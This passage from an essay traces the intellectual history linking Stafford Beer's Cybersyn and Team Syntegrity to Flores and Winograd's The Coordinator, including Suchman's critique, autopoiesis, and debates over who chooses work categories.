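Winograd (1994), in *Categories, Disciplines, and Social Coordination*, answered with a story about his grandfather, who started a small business early in the twentieth century. At first he paid for things from his pocket and put his earnings back into it. As the business grew, he had to keep proper books, partly because his memory was not enough for the tax authorities. Winograd argued that a company with 10,000 employees and thousands of suppliers, most of whom never meet, needs to keep similar records of requests and promises. He also said that the theory only had to be useful for building something and was not meant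 as a full account of human behaviour.

The bookkeeping comparison is a good reply to the complaint that standard categories are oppressive in themselves. It fits The Coordinator less well, because a ledger entry normally records a payment already made, whereas the label on a message changes what the message says. Flores and colleagues had acknowledged this. Once there is a "Request" option, choosing "free-form" suggests that the sender is not asking for anything, so it becomes hard to raise an idea tentatively to see how people react.

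The comparison also leaves out power. Ben's menu includes "Decline" whether or not Ana is his boss, but if she is, he may not dare to choose it, and she will have his promise on record. Winograd had himself listed authority among the things his approach did not account for, and mentioned that new technology could make it easier to monitor people's performance in detail.

In his reply, Winograd accepted several of Suchman's points. He wrote that explicit records suit some kinds of work better than others, and that the people who do the work must help design them. He and his colleagues had had much more success with engineering change orders in a large manufacturing division than with researchers in a telecommunications laboratory. One would expect this from Suchman's argument, since engineers who already fill in forms for every change lose less when a program requires categories than researchers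 used to open-ended talk do.

The journal then published twelve commentaries on the exchange, and Suchman (1995) replied to both Winograd and the commentators in *Speech Acts and Voices*. She granted that her criticism rested on what the designers had written and not on a study of people using the program. This is a serious limit, because she had identified a way The Coordinator could serve managers at the expense of their staff but had not shown that it did so in any particular office. But she also made an argument that the bookkeeping story does not answer. Even if the program made an organisation more effective, she would still want to know whose idea of effectiveness it served, since managers' concerns can easily pass for everyone's. Winograd was willing to let workers help design the flow of their own work, but the categories of request and promise were already built into the program.

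### Tools and ways of being

Suchman objected partly because the designers were open about wanting to change people. Flores and colleagues described technology as "the design of practices and possibilities", not of physical things. Winograd and Flores called this ontological design, meaning that people who design tools also design ways of being, since a new tool changes what its users can do, what they notice and how they see themselves.

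The Coordinator was a deliberate attempt at this, and it grew out of courses in which Flores taught people to communicate better. Users who must choose between "Request" and "Offer" have to ask what they are trying to do. Flores and his colleagues expected users to absorb the habit and start noticing promises away from the screen. They knew that critics called such programs "missionary software", and replied that people who felt manipulated would probably reject, ignore or subvert the technology.

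The philosopher B. Scot Rousse has since taken up the idea at the Topos Institute, a research organisation that wants technology to help people make sense of things together. In *Care at the Edge of Automation*, Rousse (2025) writes that the smartphone put people in constant contact and changed how they hear about events, find their way around and look for company, as well as making phone calls convenient. He wants designers of AI to ask which tasks are worth automating before they ask how to automate them. As an example of the ambition he distrusts, he quotes Simon's 1965 prediction that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

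The smartphone changed its users, but such a change is much harder to foresee and steer than to recognize afterwards. Flores and colleagues conceded that a system may do the opposite of what its designers wanted, and concluded that designers should plan social changes jointly with the people who will live with them. Suchman went further and asked who the "we" are that claim the right to redesign other people's work.

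Her question applies to one of Rousse's examples. He describes a ride-sharing app as a request, "pick me up", met by a promise that a driver is on the way. The passenger and the driver do make commitments to each other, and either may cancel, much as in the 1986 diagram. But the company that runs the app decides which moves appear on their screens, and a driver can make a counteroffer only if the company has provided a button for it.

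## What Flores kept from Beer and what he gave up

In print, Flores acknowledged Beer only briefly. The preface to *Understanding Computers and Cognition* mentions Flores's part in a large project to apply cybernetics to management, and refers readers to Beer's 1975 book *Platform for Change*. Winograd and Flores then name Heidegger, Gadamer, Maturana and Austin as thinkers who helped them make sense of their practical experience. They do not name Beer there, but they also say that they have not tried to trace where ideas came from or to give everyone proper credit, so his absence proves little.

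*Cybernetic Revolutionaries*, drawing on interviews, reports that Flores still found the law of requisite variety and the viable system model useful, but decided that they were not enough for what he had faced as a minister. Just after the coup, the military held him on Dawson Island, in the far south, where he and other prisoners tried to work out why the government had failed. Flores, still reasoning in Beer's terms, offered them a cybernetic explanation. Sergio Bitar, the former mining minister, used cybernetics in a history he published in 1986. He argued that the government disrupted the markets that had been regulating the economy, which gave it many more situations to deal with, and did not build its own controls fast enough. Flores's doubts about cybernetics grew as he read more.

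### Common ground

Both men wanted to understand how people in an organisation coordinate their work, and Flores studied Beer on this subject. Bernardo Andrews, a friend of Flores since they were both 17, recalls that Flores set up study groups on Wiener and Beer at the Catholic University (*Bernardo Andrews*, an interview for Evgeny Morozov's podcast The Santiago Boys).

It is less clear that Flores got his interest in conversation from Beer. Andrews remembers telling Flores, when Flores was at CORFO, that they needed to understand what people do at work. They soon found that interactions at work were hard to classify. Years later Flores called Andrews from California, reminded him of an old discussion about communication and said he had found an answer. If Andrews is right, the question came at least partly from running state companies. But Andrews was looking back over fifty years, and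 had worked for Flores in between.

Beer did teach the Cybersyn team something similar. In *Cybersyn*, an essay written half a century after the project, Espejo says his first talks with Beer in 1971 helped him distinguish information from communication. He came to see what was wrong with systems that ran on old data instead of on people talking to each other as things happened. Flores may have learned the same lesson from Beer, but that is an inference.

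Both men also thought computers should help people rather than replace them. When critics doubted that Chile could build such an advanced system, Beer answered that Cybersyn relied on many "human interfaces". Winograd and Flores called the computer "a structured dynamic communication medium". Again, the link is only an inference. Flores could have found the idea elsewhere, such as in the work of Douglas Engelbart, who had been arguing in California since the early 1960s that computers should extend people's abilities. But Beer gave the computer a bigger role than Flores did, since Cybersyn's software selected which figures to bring to a manager's attention.

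The case for continuity is weakest on local autonomy. Beer wanted each plant to have as much freedom as the survival of the whole allowed. He called this "effective freedom" and thought it could in principle be calculated. Cybersyn's design at least gave a plant some time before others heard of its problems, whereas the Coordinator let a person decline a request but offered no protection from a superior.

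### Maturana, Varela and autopoiesis

The best-documented idea that Beer and Flores shared was autopoiesis, or self-production. Maturana and a younger biologist, Francisco Varela, developed it to explain what makes something alive. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that makes its own components, and those components keep the processes going and separate the system from its surroundings. For example, a cell makes the molecules of its membrane, and the membrane holds together the chemistry that makes them. A car is not autopoietic, because other machines make its parts.

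Maturana and Varela wrote up their theory of autopoiesis in 1971. According to Poyser's *Emoción y finalidad en los sistemas vivos*, publishers abroad rejected the text, and the University of Chile published it in Spanish in 1973. Beer's preface to it is in Maturana and Varela's *Autopoiesis and Cognition* (1980).

Flores seems to have met these ideas directly in Chile. Sáez Rubilar, in *El problema de la autopoiesis y los sistemas históricos*, quotes Varela recalling that he and Maturana asked Beer for a preface because he responded so warmly, and that Flores and other Cybersyn colleagues were also an attentive audience. Members of the team had also formed a study group, the Group of 14, and both biologists accepted invitations to speak to it. Beer's project helped bring these people together, but neither account describes Beer introducing Flores to the theory, which was new to Beer as well.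 Flores credits Maturana with leading him to Heidegger.

Beer had believed that information, in the form of codes and messages, was "the whole story of the viable system". Maturana and Varela argued that codes and messages belong to an observer's description of a living thing, not to the living thing itself. Beer wrote in his preface that he first found this outrageous, then concluded that he and most others in cybernetics had been wrong. Varela dated the preface to 1972, when Beer's team was assigning codes to stocks of polyester.

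Beer then went further than the biologists and argued that firms, schools, hospitals and whole countries are autopoietic, and therefore alive. He thought this explained why they are so hard to reform. For example, he argued that a country trying to become socialist can never fully succeed, because it is part of an international capitalist system that also maintains itself. Varela was sceptical, and thought it an abuse of language to stretch the idea of a cell's membrane to cover the "edge" of a group of people. This is a good objection, because a firm hires its staff rather than producing them the way a cell produces its molecules.

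Beer used Maturana's biology to explain why institutions persist. Flores made more use of what Maturana said about language, and drew on the biology to explain what happens when people talk. In an earlier essay in the same volume, Maturana wrote that "language does not transmit information" but lets speakers build a common frame of reference in which they can cooperate. Winograd and Flores likewise described communication as a process "of commitment and interpretation", not of transmitting information. They added the idea of commitment, which they took from speech act theory.

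### From variety to promises

Flores described his break with Beer's approach in an interview with Medina. He said his difficulty in Allende's cabinet had been "the configuration of reality, persuading other people," not variety.

If the shops run out of cooking oil, a minister may blame hoarding, while a shopkeeper may blame an official price too low to cover costs. Having more ways to respond will not settle their disagreement.

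Flores also came to think that he had not governed by analysis at all. Heidegger used the word "thrownness" for how people find themselves in the middle of a situation and must act without first standing back from it. Flores said that as a minister he had no time to perfect what he was doing and could only "feel it". He also noticed that whatever a minister says has consequences. According to Medina, Flores concluded that management through variety control left out intuition, past experience, culture and the need to communicate deliberately.

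Flores did not think the law of requisite variety was false. He complained that it gave little help to a minister who had to persuade people by the evening. Beer could have answered that the law only sets a minimum number of responses and leaves open where a manager should get them, and that experience and intuition are two good sources. This would defend the law without addressing Flores's complaint.

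The software built on each man's ideas shows what changed. Suppose a textile plant is running out of polyester. Cybersyn issues an alert when the stock figure falls below its normal range, perhaps before anyone at the plant has noticed, but it doesn't show who has agreed to deal with the shortage. The Coordinator can't detect the shortage, so it does nothing until someone asks for polyester. Once a supplier has promised a delivery by Friday, the program records who promised what to whom.

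Beer also proposed Cyberfolk, a system in which citizens would turn a dial to show how satisfied they were with the government. It never got beyond a plan. *Stafford Beer and the legacy of Cybersyn* (Leonard, 2015) describes a version for factories, where workers would adjust a shared dial. Managers would see the reading, and the workers would know that they had seen it. In Flores's terms, the dial is a poor way of communicating, because turning it makes no request and obliges no one to reply. But it is anonymous, so a worker who is afraid to send the boss a signed request might still use it.

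Flores also gave up modeling the whole organization. The Coordinator tracked each conversation separately, so a company could use it without first mapping itself onto Beer's nested levels. But people can keep all their promises and still get a bad result. If three managers each order enough polyester for the whole plant and their suppliers all deliver on time, the plant ends up with three times what it needs.

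Flores's last change was to move from working for a socialist state to working with private companies. Medina writes that by the end of the 1990s he and Beer had "switched places". Flores was a wealthy consultant, and in a book with Charles Spinosa and Hubert Dreyfus he called civil democracy with a market economy "the best political construction so far". Beer had become more interested in the problems of society. This contrast is a little overstated, because Beer did not give up business. According to Espejo, Beer for many years chaired Syncho, a consultancy that Espejo founded in the 1980s and whose clients included 3M and the chemical company Hoechst.

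Flores's politics more likely changed because of exile, a new career and his judgement of what had gone wrong in Chile than because of his theory. The theory did not require the change, since people in a state factory also make requests and promises, as they did by telex during the strike of October 1972.

### Does the attack on AI also hit Beer?

Winograd and Flores's critique of symbolic AI seems to apply to Cybersyn, since it too applied rules to symbols. If a plant cut production because its workers had agreed to repair the machines that week, the software could only report a fall in output.

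Beer also shared some of the assumptions that Winograd and Flores attacked. In an earlier design for government, he hoped to create conditions in which "competent information is free to act". Medina points out that Beer did not examine what makes information competent, or what to do when experts disagree. Beer also wrote that the right balance between central control and freedom might not always be computable but "surely exists". Winograd and Flores would have asked who was judging the balance, and for what purpose.

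In Beer's defence, he never claimed that the computer understood the economy. He defined the systems he cared about as too complicated to describe in detail, and proposed treating their parts as black boxes, which a manager can regulate by watching their inputs and outputs without knowing what happens inside. Beer needed only a few signs that a person should take a look, whereas a symbolic AI program needs a description of its subject good enough to reason from.

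Beer said something similar about what computers are for. *Operative communication* (Vehlken, 2022) quotes a passage from *Brain of the Firm* in which he wants to leave the handling of digits "inside the computer". Managers would see shapes, colours and movement, which people are good at judging, and then discuss what to do. In the factory with the broken machines, the alert would go to a manager who could explain it.

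The argument that programs cannot understand does not apply to Beer, because he did not need them to. The argument about background does apply to the choice of indicators, because although a manager can explain away a false alarm, no alarm will sound for something the engineer never thought to measure.

### Designing the conversation

Espejo later made a criticism that sounds much like Flores. In a 2014 article that Vehlken quotes, he wrote that Cybersyn had concentrated on "constructing a conversational technology rather than designing conversations". The operations room gave people screens and comfortable chairs, but no method for including them meaningfully in decisions. Beer knew that talk mattered. In *Brain of the Firm* he called informal interaction by far the most effective kind, and the plans for the room included a bar for pisco sours. But he had not worked out who should talk to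 whom, about what, and how everyone else would hear of it.

Espejo, a member of the Cybersyn team, recognised the missing conversations but, unlike Flores, did not move away from Beer. He still considers the viable system model Cybersyn's main contribution, and spent decades developing methods for applying it.

Beer's own answer was Team Syntegrity, a method he published in full in 1994. He had noticed that the best ideas at conferences come up in corridors and bars, and wanted to get the same effect on purpose. He based the method on the icosahedron, a 20-sided solid with 12 corners and 30 edges. Each corner stands for a topic and each edge for a person. An edge joins two corners, so each of the 30 people belongs to two topic teams. Five edges meet at every corner, so each team has five members.

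The participants choose the topics by writing down statements about the question that brought them together, then discussing and combining these until 12 topics remain. Each team meets three times over several days. Everyone also acts as a critic for two other teams, with time set aside to point out what those teams have missed.

The geometry lets ideas spread without anyone in charge. Suppose Ana raises an idea in the first round. She has four colleagues in each of her two teams, so eight people hear it. In the second round they take it to their other teams, where it reaches 16 more. The remaining five hear it in the third round, so all 30 people know it, even if the critics have passed nothing on.

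Team Syntegrity seems to have developed separately from Flores's work. Leonard traces it to Beer's interest, while he was still in the steel industry, in how central or marginal people are in social networks. In 1970, before he went to Chile, Beer tried out some elements of it while organising a conference.

There is little independent evidence of how well the method works. Vehlken writes that it became part of the peace talks between Israel and Palestine in 1995. Leonard, who was Beer's partner and is licensed to run the process, describes only an event organised by a research centre, where Israelis and Palestinians found several areas open to compromise. Many of them had been advising the official negotiators and hoped to continue, but a few weeks later an Israeli extremist assassinated the prime minister, Yitzhak Rabin. Her account is more specific and more believable. It also shows that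 although the method can help 30 people understand each other, it cannot commit anyone outside the room.

Flores's Coordinator helped people keep track of promises they had made, but gave a group little help in deciding what to discuss. A company could sensibly use Beer's method to settle its plans and Flores's to carry them out.

### Who chose the categories?

Both Cybersyn and The Coordinator required people to describe their work in terms someone else had chosen. In Chile, engineers decided what to measure, and Medina compares their methods to Taylorism, the practice of timing and analysing each step of a job so that managers can control it. The Coordinator's categories came from its designers, as Suchman complained.

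Beer replied that workers should control the system. After the October strike, he proposed giving them a say in designing the technology as well as using it. Medina doubts this would have worked. Few workers had the skills to build the factory models, and workers' representatives in Chile, as elsewhere, tended to become a new group of administrators. Still, Beer was proposing to let workers change the categories.

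Winograd and Flores trusted users to resist a system forced on them, and Cybersyn's history gives this some support. Many factory managers were unconvinced by the project, and the team had no authority to make them cooperate. But those managers could safely ignore a request from head office, and a clerk whose boss has installed The Coordinator may not be able to do the same.

Team Syntegrity goes furthest towards letting participants choose their own terms, since they supply the topics. But the organisers still choose the 30 participants, so they also decide whose concerns can become topics.
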